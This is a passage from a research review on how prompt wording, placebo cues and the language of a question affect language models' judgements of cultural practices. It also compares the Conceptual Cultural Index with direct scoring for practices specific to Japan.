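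Switching between a five-point and a four-point scale changes the meaning of the question, so it doesn't test reliability. The five-point scale measures whether the model prefers either option, while the four-point scale measures which way it leans if it has to choose, which it can do even when it is indifferent. The result is still a useful warning, because questions about culture often force a choice too, such as when a model has to say which country taking milk out of the refrigerator belongs to.

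### House numbers and planets

Reversing the options measures how much the format matters, but not whether a model responds to a cue's cultural content or merely to extra words. To test this, *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) borrows a method from drug trials. Just as a new drug has to do better than a sugar pill, the name of a country should change a model's answers more than a cue with no cultural meaning does.

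The researchers described a person with one of nine kinds of cue. Four were cultural: country, first name, favourite food and the word used for a relative. The other five were placebos: a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 examples, and each example had five wordings. They combined these with 50 questions from each of four datasets, which makes 270,000 prompts per model. A model's answers should change with cultural cues on two of the datasets, which cover etiquette and inferences that depend on culture. Its answers on the other two, which cover science exams and common-sense ethics, should not change with any cue.

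Three of the four models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo) varied about as much with the placebos as with the cultural cues. Llama changed as many as 15 of its 50 answers to science questions when the prompt mentioned a country or a food. The changes made no cultural sense either, since naming India changed 7 answers and naming biryani changed 14. One ethics question was about somebody picking a neighbour's prized roses. Llama labelled this acceptable when answering as a learner of the programming language Groovy, because the sentence was grammatical, but unacceptable when answering as a learner of Java.

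GPT-4 was the exception, as its answers varied less overall and mostly where they should. Its answers to the ethics questions were less stable, but some of those questions turned out to be dilemmas that different cultures might well resolve differently. In the published version of the study, Mukherjee and colleagues therefore limit their doubts to models that are unstable under arbitrary cues. The three models that failed are now obsolete, and two of them were small even in 2024. The study's design is still useful, and most studies of named countries still don't use it.

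*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports a later placebo test on stronger models, GPT-4o and a version of Claude, in which researchers added either demographic or irrelevant details to rating tasks. Some irrelevant details changed the ratings more than demographic details did, but these changes formed no pattern, while the demographic changes were more systematic. The size of a change is therefore a poor sign that a cue has worked, and it is better to check whether the answers move in the same direction each time.

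*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The test concerned race and gender in the United States, not culture, but it raises the same problem. The prompts asked for medical, legal or salary advice and signalled the user's identity through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. The researchers recorded how each signal changed the answers compared with a prompt that had none.

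The same kind of signal for Black and White users produced shifts with a correlation of 0.98. When the same group was signalled in different ways, the correlation was only 0.66. The similarity between groups is welcome, because the right advice did not depend on race, but it also means that much of the shift came from adding any name or conversation, regardless of the user's race. A researcher who compared prompts that had a Black user's name with prompts that had no name would have mistaken this for an effect of race. Explicit labels separated the groups somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.89, which is mildly encouraging for prompts that say "a Japanese person". These correlations are averages over three models, so they don't show how GPT-5.2 would do on its own.

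### Evidence that models are stable

Some evidence suggests that large models answer fairly consistently when questions are reworded. Moore and colleagues compared answers to more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics. Models with at least 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), along with GPT-4o, were about as consistent across paraphrases as the 81 people who answered the same paraphrases, or more so. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks.

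Moore and colleagues disagree with Khan and colleagues partly because they paraphrased the questions and kept the list of answers the same, whereas Khan and colleagues changed the list. Moore and colleagues also mostly offered a choice between support and opposition, so answers could not shift between intermediate options. Where they could, they recorded the probability of each option, so a slight shift in a model near the borderline counted as a small change rather than a complete reversal.

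The models answered paraphrased questions consistently, but they were still not easy to steer. When Moore and colleagues added the names of values, such as "universalism", to questions from a values questionnaire, unrelated values changed the answers more than the relevant one did.

Several tests from 2026 bring in newer models:

- *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of each prompt. Scores on a questionnaire about abstract values varied by 9.3% of their average, but decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%.
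- Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave 224 scenarios to 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when the researchers changed such things as the topic or the role the model had to play, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.
- Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions of Tao and colleagues to 12 models in 30 versions, which varied the tone and the description of the respondent. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, variation from wording and chance exceeded the spread between models.

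The result on concrete scenarios is encouraging for judgements about practices, which are also concrete. But it is an average over many scenarios, which can hide changes in single answers, such as a judgement about one practice. Eriksson and colleagues also found little change in compression when they reworded the question in the everyday norms study, but that result was an average too.

*GYROval* supports the idea that a change of wording often shifts everything together, at least across models. It gives less reason to think that the order of the options doesn't matter, because Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed in the main test. In 129 of the 141 scenarios they could classify, the answer that raised the score came second. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore get a high score every time and look stable.

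Nguyen and Ahmad's study is the least encouraging. Changing the tone between neutral, friendly and combative moved one model, Mistral 7B, by 2.4 units on the map of cultural values. For comparison, naming the country had brought GPT-4o's answers closer to the survey results by 0.85 units on average. But Mistral was the extreme case, and the steadiest model moved by at most 0.11. Nine of the 12 models were small open models, which were noisier overall than the three commercial ones.

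Newer and larger models were not always steady either. GPT-4o was too noisy on six of the ten questions by the study's criterion. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. Most of these changes must have been small, because its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale. The 42% figure compares the noise with differences between models, so it measures how often a single test can't tell one model from another, not how often wording outweighs culture.

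### How to check a prompt

A researcher who wants to know whether naming Japan has really changed a judgement can borrow from all of these designs, but first needs several paraphrases, chosen before seeing the results. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) proposes a systematic procedure for writing, testing and refining prompts before comparing answers about values. That is sensible, but a researcher who refines a prompt until its answers look stable, and then reports only that prompt, hides how much the answers vary with the wording.

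For the same budget, adding paraphrases reduces error more than adding repeats. Let W be the variance between wordings and R the variance between repeats of the same wording. With w wordings and r repeats of each, the average has an error variance of W/w + R/(wr). Thirty repeats of one wording give W + R/30, while three repeats of each of ten wordings cost the same and give W/10 + R/30. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

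The answer scale should also run in both directions. Reversing the order of the options shows whether a model prefers a position in the list. Reversing the statement, from "this is normal" to "this is unusual", shows whether the model tends to agree with anything, which seems to be common. Didenko and colleagues report that Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agreed with the ordinary statements tended to disagree with the reversed ones (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), while models that agreed with the ordinary statements tended to agree with the reversed ones too (0.61 to 0.81).

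Finally, the researcher needs a control cue with no cultural meaning, such as a house number, placed where the country's name would be and in the same kind of sentence. The invented example below shows why. A model rates how acceptable it is to talk on the phone on a train, from 0 to 1, and reversed ratings are flipped back so that a higher number always means more acceptable.

| Version of the question | No cue | "Lives at number 44" | "Lives in Japan" | Japan minus number 44 |
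|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A, usual order | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Wording A, reversed order | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| Wording B, usual order | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Wording B, reversed order | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

Naming Japan appears to lower the rating by 0.25, but the house number used as a control lowers it by 0.10, so only 0.15 is due to Japan. The ratings for Japan range from 0.25 to 0.50. The difference between Japan and the control varies much less, from −0.10 to −0.20, because most of the effect of wording and order is the same in both columns. The researcher should therefore subtract the control rating from the Japan rating in each row and report the average difference of −0.15 together with its range. Somebody who compared wording B in the usual order without a cue with wording B in reversed order with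 Japan would have got 0.50 both times and wrongly concluded that naming the country has no effect.

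## The language of the question

In February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, described kimchi differently in different languages. According to The Korea Times' *DeepSeek claims kimchi's origin as 'Korea' in Korean, 'China' in Chinese*, the Korean answer described kimchi as a signature Korean food, the Chinese answer gave its origin as China, not Korea, and the English answer described it only as related to Korea. Reuters corroborated the agency's findings, according to Yim's *DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data*.

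The agency found the same pattern for Dano, a festival that falls on the same day as China's Dragon Boat Festival. DeepSeek described Dano as a Korean tradition when asked in Korean, but as a Chinese holiday when asked in Chinese or English. Asking in English therefore did not produce a neutral answer, even though an English-speaking user has no obvious side in the matter.

The agency also tested ChatGPT and CLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver, and each gave the same answers in every language. Kimchi is an unusual case because countries dispute its origin, and DeepSeek's developers may have trained it to take the Chinese side on sensitive subjects. A spy agency is also not an impartial reviewer of a foreign app. But the language of a question also affects answers on subjects that aren't politically sensitive, usually without the user intending it.

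### How a language carries a culture

The language of a question can affect the answer in one way through the training text. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), a study of whether models can detect stereotypes, gives the usual reasoning that text in a culture's dominant language probably contains knowledge that is scarcer in other languages. The same text also creates associations between the language and a country. A Japanese article about weddings is usually about weddings in Japan and doesn't need to mention the country, so a model trained on many such articles may assume Japan whenever the text is Japanese. This assumption helps when the user is asking about Japan but harms the answer to a question about which country a custom comes from.

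The model may also treat the language as a clue to where the user lives. This is often sensible, since someone who asks for the emergency number in Korean probably needs the Korean one. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), researchers asked models for advice in English or in the user's native language, with or without stating the user's country. Even when the prompt stated the country, using the native language moved Claude's answers further towards collectivist values. Gemini's answers moved towards personal autonomy instead, and another model's answers followed the stated country whatever the language.

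A model that works out a user's country from clues may also answer differently than if the user had stated it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) compared adding "I am from ..." to a conversation with filling it with details from a particular culture. Stating that the user was from Brazil changed Gemini 3.1's answers less often than stating any other country, but Brazilian details changed them more often than details from any other culture. The figures for single countries are imprecise, and the clues were cultural details, not the language of the question.

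Finally, translation can change the question. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) report an example from the official translations of the World Values Survey, which asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage. A model that gives a stricter answer in Arabic may be answering a different question.

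These routes need different remedies. Stating the user's country should correct a wrong guess about where the user lives, but it can't repair a bad translation or supply facts that the training text lacks.

The language of the instruction and the language of the item may also affect the model's judgement in different ways. If somebody asks in English whether a Japanese sentence describes a custom specific to Japan, the English instruction gives little evidence of where the user lives, but the sentence itself points to Japan. Most experiments translate the whole prompt, so they measure the two effects together.

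### Whose dish is it?

Russian and Ukrainian are closely related languages, and the cuisines of Russia and Ukraine overlap. In *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025) used the two languages to test whether the language of a question affects which country a model attributes a dish to. Their dataset, BORSCH, has 1,147 dishes named in Russian and 823 named in Ukrainian. They started from Wikidata, a public database, but fewer than a fifth of its dishes in either language came from post-Soviet countries, so they found more by searching web text for phrases that often come before a dish's name. People then filtered the results.

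The main experiment used 433 post-Soviet dishes with names in both languages. Annotators researched where each dish came from and could list several countries. For chak-chak, a cake older than the Soviet Union, they listed Russia, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan.

Lavrouk and colleagues asked two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B, where each dish came from, using five wordings of the question. Related models that can process images answered the same question about photographs. The score was the number of countries in both the model's answer and the annotators' list, divided by the number in either. For chak-chak, the annotators listed five countries, including Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan but not Turkey, so "Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan" scores 2/5 and "Kazakhstan and Turkey" scores 1/6.

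The models named Russia too often when asked in Russian, and Ukraine too often when asked in Ukrainian. This was clearest for the dishes that belong to both countries, which make up 35% of the set, or about 150 dishes.

The accuracy score can't reveal this bias. If a dish comes only from Russia and Ukraine, the answers "Russia" and "Ukraine" each score 1/2, so a model could switch completely from one to the other without changing its score. A researcher has to check which country the model left out to find the bias.

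The effect was weaker with photographs of dishes than with their names. With photographs, only the instruction was in Russian or Ukrainian. This suggests that the instruction language has some effect by itself and that the dish's name adds to it. The evidence is weak, though, because the image tests used different models and a photograph gives different information from a name.

To find out why the models made mistakes, Lavrouk and colleagues searched mC4, a large public collection of web text from 2019. For each dish, they counted the documents that mentioned it together with a country. The models did better on dishes that often appeared with the right country, but the share of these documents that named the right country mattered more than the number. Models may still struggle to identify a dish's country if the dish appears a thousand times with that country but three thousand times with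 others.

They then read, for each language, 400 sentences that mentioned a dish alongside the wrong country. In Russian and Ukrainian, unlike in English, many of these pairings came from errors in extracting the text from web pages. Others arose because the dish's name had a second meaning, the text mentioned a place in passing, or the writer was wrong about the origin.

Many Ukrainians mix Russian words, especially nouns, into their Ukrainian, and the names of dishes in the two languages differ by only 2.3 letters on average ("pie" is *pyrih* in Ukrainian and *pirog* in Russian). Russian names made up 41% of dish mentions in the Ukrainian text, while Ukrainian names made up 17% in the Russian text. When answering in Ukrainian, the models did worst on dishes whose two names were about equally common and better on dishes with one dominant name, whether Ukrainian or Russian.

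This explains the errors better than it explains the pull towards one country. Lavrouk and colleagues linked the pairings in the text to accuracy, but not to how often a model chose the country associated with the language. A model that guessed where the user lived could show the same pull. The text collection is also only a stand-in for the training data of Llama and Qwen.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that models know a culture best in its own language. The models described what each dish looked like, an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures, and a program compared the pictures with real photographs. The descriptions in Russian were better than those in Ukrainian, even for dishes from Ukraine.

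### Questions that name no country

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) measured the same pull across 24 languages. Its dataset, CROQ, has 1,320 questions on subjects from family life to commodity markets. One question is what traditional dances exist "in region/place", and the prompt instructed the model to choose the place. Eight models answered every question in every language, and another model identified the countries in the answers.

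Depending on the model, between 43% and 78% of the answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. By language, the share was 31% for English, 36% for Russian and 48% for Chinese, but 79% for Bengali and 83% for Assamese, which is spoken mainly in north-eastern India. The models tended to mention more countries when answering in languages with more web text (a rank correlation of 0.84).

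The training text could explain this, because English text covers the whole world while Assamese text is mostly about local life. The model could also be guessing where the user is from, since someone who writes in Assamese is very probably Indian and someone who writes in English could be from anywhere. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

When the models referred to a country where the question's language isn't spoken, it was most often Japan or the United States. In English, the eight models referred to Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 answers, or about 27 times per 100 answers. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared several models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and found that this training concentrated the references on Japan and the United States. The comparison was only in English, so it doesn't show when models begin to favour the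 countries where a language is spoken.

None of these choices was wrong, since the prompt asked the model to pick a place and a local one is reasonable. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice that didn't require the model to pick a place. The requests covered subjects such as health, business and education, were modelled on real conversations, and contained no cultural references. Five open models answered in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. Jain and Chopra translated the answers into English and had another model assign each to one of six cultures. It matched most of them to the culture of the original language.

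This is weaker evidence of a failure of containment than it first appears, because the test made a match easy to find. The six cultures corresponded to the six languages, and the grader had no option for "no particular culture". Translated text may also keep traces of the original phrasing. Some of the difference may be useful, since advice on starting a business in Brazil should not assume American law.

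Jain and Chopra also translated more than 750 factual questions about customs in 29 regions and put them to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. Its accuracy differed significantly between languages. As a control, they added random strings to the questions, an idea taken from the placebo test of Mukherjee and colleagues. The strings lowered accuracy, but the choice of string made little difference, so the language had an effect beyond that of meaningless extra text. That effect need not be cultural, because a model may just be worse at reading Swahili. In the advice test, all five models gave poorer answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English.

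### Using the language or naming the culture

The studies so far show that changing the language of a question changes a model's answers. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested whether it brings them closer to the answers of people in the matching country, and compared it with naming the culture. They put 24 questions from Hofstede's survey and 39 from the World Values Survey to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They paired 11 languages with 11 countries, such as Japanese with Japan and Hindi with India, and native speakers checked the translations.

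Each question came in four variants:

- in the local language, with no perspective requested
- in the local language, with the words "reply from the perspective of a human"
- in the local language, with a named culture, as in "reply from the perspective of a Japanese person"
- in English, with the same named culture.

The researchers ran every combination 12 times, for a total of 332,640 answers. They left the prompts that specified no perspective out of the main analysis, because the models kept switching between answering as a person and answering as a machine. When asked how important leisure was, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", the latter with the explanation that an AI doesn't need leisure. The test of language alone therefore uses the prompts that ask for a human perspective.

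Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared the answers with survey results in two ways. For each question or Hofstede dimension, they checked whether the countries that scored high in the survey also scored high in the model's answers. For each country, they checked whether the model gave high ratings to the same questions as people did. The table gives the average correlations.

| Comparison with the survey | Local language, no culture named | Local language, culture named | English, culture named |
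|---|---|---|---|
| Between countries, Hofstede dimensions | .10 | .28 | .53 |
| Between countries, World Values Survey questions | .23 | .38 | .44 |
| Between questions within a country, World Values Survey | .47 | .57 | .55 |

Naming the culture in English worked better than asking in its language on all three measures. Combining the two did worse than naming the culture in English for comparisons between countries, and about as well for comparisons within a country. The first two rows matter more for judgements of specificity.

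The answers to Hofstede's questions varied more when only the language changed than when the questions stayed in English and only the named culture changed. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.21 for language and 0.15 for the named culture. But most of the variation due to language had little to do with how the countries differ.

Some of the effect of language probably comes from the wording of the questions. On Hofstede's long-term orientation, Turkish prompts that named no culture scored −0.21, while the other ten languages scored between −0.05 and 0.10. When the prompts asked for a Turkish perspective, the score was −0.28 in Turkish but −0.06 in English. In the survey of people, Turkey is near the middle of the 11 countries. If the wording of the Turkish questions lowers the score, it will distort any comparison between Turkey and its neighbours,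 even when the prompt names Turkey.

The averages combine very different results for different countries. Naming the culture in a prompt written in the country's language gave a better match than naming it in English for Brazil, China, India, Japan and Turkey, but a worse one for Egypt, Germany, Iran, the Netherlands and Russia. For the United States the two prompts are the same English text, so the small difference between their correlations (.86 and .87) suggests that chance has little effect. When no culture was named, prompts in Russian matched Russian respondents less well than prompts in the other languages did.

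Neither the language of the prompt nor a request for a particular cultural perspective overcame the models' defaults. Whatever the prompt, the answers usually matched those from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States best. Answers to Hindi prompts had a correlation of .70 with those of American respondents and only .25 with those of Indian respondents. English prompts asking for an Indian perspective did no better, at .72 and .20.

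The tests in *LLMs and Cultural Values* ran between November 2024 and April 2025, so all ten models are now old. Eriksson and colleagues used models from 2025 and 2026 in the everyday norms study, and found that translating a prompt that already named the society slightly improved the correlations. Evidence on language from other tasks is also mixed. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports small differences between Chinese and English prompts. Some matched the direction psychologists find among people, but in a task about interpreting scenes the difference went the other way.

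### The case for language as a control

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports a greater benefit from changing the language. Liu and colleagues tested how language affects eight models' estimates of how people answered the World Values Survey. They translated the instructions, worked examples and questions together, covering ten countries and eight languages. They used three kinds of prompt. The first named no country, the second asked the model to answer as a member of the country, and the third also gave examples of the country's real survey results. Matching the language to the country improved the score in more than 82% of 240 cases.

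The scores for China and Germany, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, show what the language adds:

| Prompt | China, all models | Germany, all models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | .812 | .841 | .835 | .883 |
| Local language, no country named | .837 | .861 | .860 | .880 |
| English, country named | .836 | .861 | .895 | .913 |
| Local language, country named | .859 | .877 | .898 | .913 |

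On average, using the local language helped as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more than either alone. This is a better result for language than Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found. But the averages include several weaker models. For GPT-5, the strongest of the eight, naming the country helped much more than changing the language, and changing the language added almost nothing once the prompt named the country.

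Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they measured. Liu and colleagues scored each country separately, so a general shift away from an American default can improve the scores for both China and Germany. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's comparison between countries, a shift that affects every country equally does not improve the score. Their comparison within a country is closer to Liu and colleagues' method, and there the two studies nearly agree, since using both controls worked slightly better.

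Liu and colleagues' choice of countries also gave prompting in the local language an advantage. They included only countries where the World Values Survey used a single language, so that the people and the model answered in the same language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté paired India with Hindi, although the survey interviewed Indians in six languages. The model's answers to their Hindi prompts could have closely matched those of Hindi speakers and still differed from the national average.

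Asking a model in the language of the survey also gives it the wording that respondents answered. The German question about casual sex refers to fleeting relationships, so a model given that question has a better chance of predicting Germans' answers than one given the English question. This helps anyone who wants to predict survey results, but it is not evidence that asking in German makes a model reflect German culture.

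The 240 cases all pair a country with its own language, so they lack a useful control. If Chinese prompts bring answers closer to Chinese opinion, Korean or German prompts might do so too, perhaps because any language other than English weakens an American default. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté made this comparison and found that using a country's own language, without naming a culture, raised the correlation within the country by an average of only .08 over prompts in other languages. Naming the culture raised it by .16, whether the prompt was in English or the local language.

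With a strong model, then, the priority is to name the country, and the user can choose whichever language is convenient. With an older or smaller model, the local language is also worth trying, but somebody should check the translation and test the prompt on questions with known answers. Neither study tested the language of the instructions separately from the language of the items, so they don't show whether translating only the instructions would be enough.

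### One language, many countries

The language of a prompt can't distinguish between countries that share it. The World Values Survey interviews people only in Spanish in 12 countries, and Liu and colleagues tested three of them: Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. If Spanish is the only cue, the model gets the same prompt for all three, so its answers can differ only by chance. Liu and colleagues found that this cue worked better for languages used by a single country, and suggest that Spanish may bring out the average opinion of the Spanish-speaking world. Some of these countries produce far more text than others, so the average is probably weighted towards them.

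The results of CROQ hide this problem. The models chose a Spanish-speaking country in 66% of their Spanish answers, but that figure does not distinguish between Spain, Mexico and Bolivia, so an answer about Spain would count as a success even if the user were Bolivian. The 31% for English covers both the United States and India, whose cultures have little in common.

Russian shows how this can harm the smaller countries that share a language. The World Values Survey also interviewed people in Russian in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Ukraine. When a user in Kyrgyzstan asks about a local dish in Russian, the language pulls the models towards Russia, and the models in the BORSCH study were already weak on dishes from Central Asia and the Caucasus. Lavrouk and colleagues asked several popular models in Russian about *kyvyrma*, a pastry from Gagauzia, a region of Moldova where many people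 speak Russian. None of the models named Moldova, and each chose a different post-Soviet country.

A language can also be spoken mainly in one region of a country. The 83% for Assamese counts every reference to India, whether the answer described Assam or Delhi. Indian regions differ so much that an answer about India could still be as foreign to an Assamese reader as one about another country.

Where countries share a language, the prompt also has to name the country, and even that may not be enough, as Eriksson and colleagues found with Arabic prompts about Algeria and Saudi Arabia. Japan is easier to distinguish from its neighbours by language, because Japanese, Korean and Chinese are separate languages. Results from East Asia may therefore make language look like a better control than it would be in Latin America or the Arab world. Even for Japan, writing a sentence in Japanese could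 lead the model to rate an ordinary practice, such as taking milk out of the refrigerator, as more Japanese than it is, so it is worth comparing the same sentence's scores in Japanese and English.

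## Scoring a practice by how common it is elsewhere

To calculate the Conceptual Cultural Index (CCI), Ohashi and Iyatomi never ask a model whether a practice is Japanese. Their method has three steps:

1. The prompt gives the model a sentence and a list of countries, and asks how common or familiar the sentence is in each, from 0 to 1. Each answer is a generality score.
2. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the researchers send the prompt three times and average the scores for each country.
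3. They subtract the average score of the comparison countries from the score of the target country.

If p stands for a generality score and the comparison set has n countries, the formula is:

CCI = p(target) − [p(country 1) + … + p(country n)] ÷ n

The result lies between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 when a practice is very common in the target country and unknown in all the others, and −1 when the reverse is true.

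On their code page, Ohashi and Iyatomi give the example of a Japanese sentence about scattering beans at Setsubun. The model Qwen2.5 7B gave it a generality score of 0.950 for Japan, 0.200 for China, 0.100 for South Korea and 0.050 for the United States. The scores for the other three countries average 0.117, so the index is 0.950 − 0.117 = 0.833.

Another example on the page is an English sentence about taking milk out of the refrigerator, with the United States as the target and 18 countries for comparison. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave the United States a generality score of 0.950 and the other countries an average of 0.908, so the index is 0.042. The same answers yield an index for every other country on the list, including 0.007 for Japan and −0.135 for Indonesia, which had the lowest generality score.

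These 19 values add up to zero for any sentence, because the index is a country's score minus the average of all 19 scores, multiplied by 19/18. The index therefore depends only on differences between countries, and the models in Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms underestimated such differences by about half. If models underestimate differences in generality scores in the same way, the index will be too close to zero.

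An index near zero can mean that a practice is common everywhere, which is how Ohashi and Iyatomi read it, but a practice that exists nowhere also gets zero, and one found only in France gets −0.056 for Japan (0 − 1/18). The generality scores are worth keeping because they differ between these cases.

The prompt also includes an instruction to answer around 0.5 when unsure. Suppose a model gives bean-throwing at Setsubun a score of 0.950 for Japan but has no information about other countries. If it follows the instruction, the index drops to 0.950 − 0.5 = 0.45, the same as if half the people elsewhere threw beans. A model that scores how familiar a practice is, rather than how common, will also make Japan's most famous customs look less specific to Japan than its obscure ones. Many Americans know what sumo is, for example, but very few practise it.

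### Direct scoring and the 400 sentences

The simpler alternative is direct scoring, in which the model gives one number between 0 ("globally common") and 1 ("unique to the target"). The prompt names only the target country, so the model has to determine which other countries are relevant.

Ohashi and Iyatomi compared the two methods with Japan as the target. GPT-5 wrote 300 short Japanese sentences about Japanese customs and 300 about ordinary events that could happen anywhere. The researchers removed duplicates and clear mistakes by hand and kept 200 of each kind. Five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters scored all 400 sentences. Two of them, Llama 3.1 Swallow and llm-jp 3.1, specialise in Japanese. For the index, the list was the G20's 19 member countries.

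The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen sentence about Japanese customs scores higher than a randomly chosen general one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table also gives the median score for each kind of sentence.

| Model | AUC, direct scoring | AUC, CCI | Medians, direct scoring (Japanese / general) | Medians, CCI (Japanese / general) |
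|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.816 | 0.884 | 0.815 / 0.800 | 0.800 / 0.505 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.870 / 0.800 | 0.778 / 0.648 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | 0.842 | 0.945 | 0.950 / 0.850 | 0.761 / 0.324 |
| llm-jp 3.1 13B | 0.768 | 0.908 | 0.800 / 0.785 | 0.869 / 0.568 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.880 / 0.100 | 0.836 / 0.063 |

The index clearly outperformed direct scoring for Qwen and the two Japanese models, raising the AUC by 0.07 to 0.14. Direct scoring was ahead by 0.007 for Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss-20b, but that difference is too small to matter. By a standard approximation, an AUC from 200 sentences of each kind has a standard error of about 0.02 near 0.8 and 0.01 near 0.96.

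The best model in the test, gpt-oss-20b, gained no accuracy from the index. It may have had an advantage, because OpenAI also made GPT-5, which wrote the sentences. Still, today's leading models are far stronger, and they may not need the index to separate these two kinds of sentence either. Ohashi and Iyatomi argue that the index is still easier to interpret, since anyone can look up the countries where the model rates a practice as common. That seems right, and with a strong model, interpretability may be a better reason to use the index than accuracy.

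The medians make direct scoring look worse than it was. Qwen's medians differed by only 0.015, yet its AUC was 0.816. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so Qwen must have ranked the sentences fairly well even though many of its scores were close together. A user who counted everything above 0.5 as Japanese would misclassify at least half of the general sentences. Someone with a few dozen labelled examples could pick a better threshold and avoid much of this error.

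The index may also have benefited from being averaged over more runs. Every median for direct scoring is a multiple of 0.005, as a single run of two-decimal scores would produce, while averages of three runs would often fall between those multiples. If direct scoring was run only once, part of the index's lead may come from its extra runs rather than from comparing countries.

The test covers only the two ends of the scale. It shows that the index separates a shrine visit from waiting for a train, but not whether a practice that scores 0.6 is more specific to Japan than one that scores 0.4. The "Japan-specific" label is also loose. When Ohashi and Iyatomi asked GPT-5 for Japan-specific sentences, one of their examples was taking off one's shoes at the entrance, which is just as normal in South Korea.

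### Does a Japanese sentence get a higher score?

Ohashi and Iyatomi suggest that direct scoring is sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the language of the input. In the Japanese version of the paper, they mention only the language. If they are right about the language, the instructions failed, because both prompts tell the model to interpret the statement regardless of its language.

Neither version reports an experiment that varied the language. The sentences were all in Japanese and the instructions in English. Under direct scoring, four of the five models gave general sentences a median of about 0.8. The Japanese text may have made general activities, such as waiting for a train, seem Japanese. This is plausible because Jain and Chopra found that the language of a question affects even general advice. But the models may just tend to give high scores.

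Such habits are well documented. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models grade a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. Some models gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave both answers the same grade in more than 40% of cases. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look good when a model sees them in isolation. The models were grading quality, so these habits may not fully carry over to grading cultural specificity.

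Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, studied the preference for certain numbers more directly. They asked five open models to pick a random number from the rating scale. An unbiased model would pick each number equally often, so any departure from that shows a preference. They then subtracted this preference when the model rated real texts. One of the five was Llama 3.1 8B, which Ohashi and Iyatomi also used. When it rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, the correction cut its typical error from 3.0 points to 1.5. The correction barely helped with rating the helpfulness of chatbot answers.

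A tendency to give high scores would also explain why subtraction helps, because a shift that raises every country's score equally cancels out, as long as no score reaches the maximum of 1. Direct scoring subtracts nothing, so the whole shift stays in the result.

But the habit can't explain everything in the table. General sentences should have an index near zero, and only gpt-oss-20b came close. Llama 3.1's median was 0.648, so it rated the event in a typical general sentence as far more common in Japan than in the other 18 countries. Something favoured Japan in particular, even though the prompt for generality scores doesn't identify the target country.

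The Japanese text is the most obvious explanation, though the models may also overrate Japan in any language or react to its place in the list. The index's results are therefore better evidence for an effect of language than the direct scores are. They also suggest that language can affect the index, because an increase in the score for Japan alone directly changes the result.

A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Translate the general sentences into Portuguese, and score both versions for both Japan and Brazil. These invented figures show what direct scoring would give in each pure case:

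| Sentence language | Target country | Score if the model favours high numbers | Score if the language matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Japanese | Brazil | 0.8 | 0.2 |
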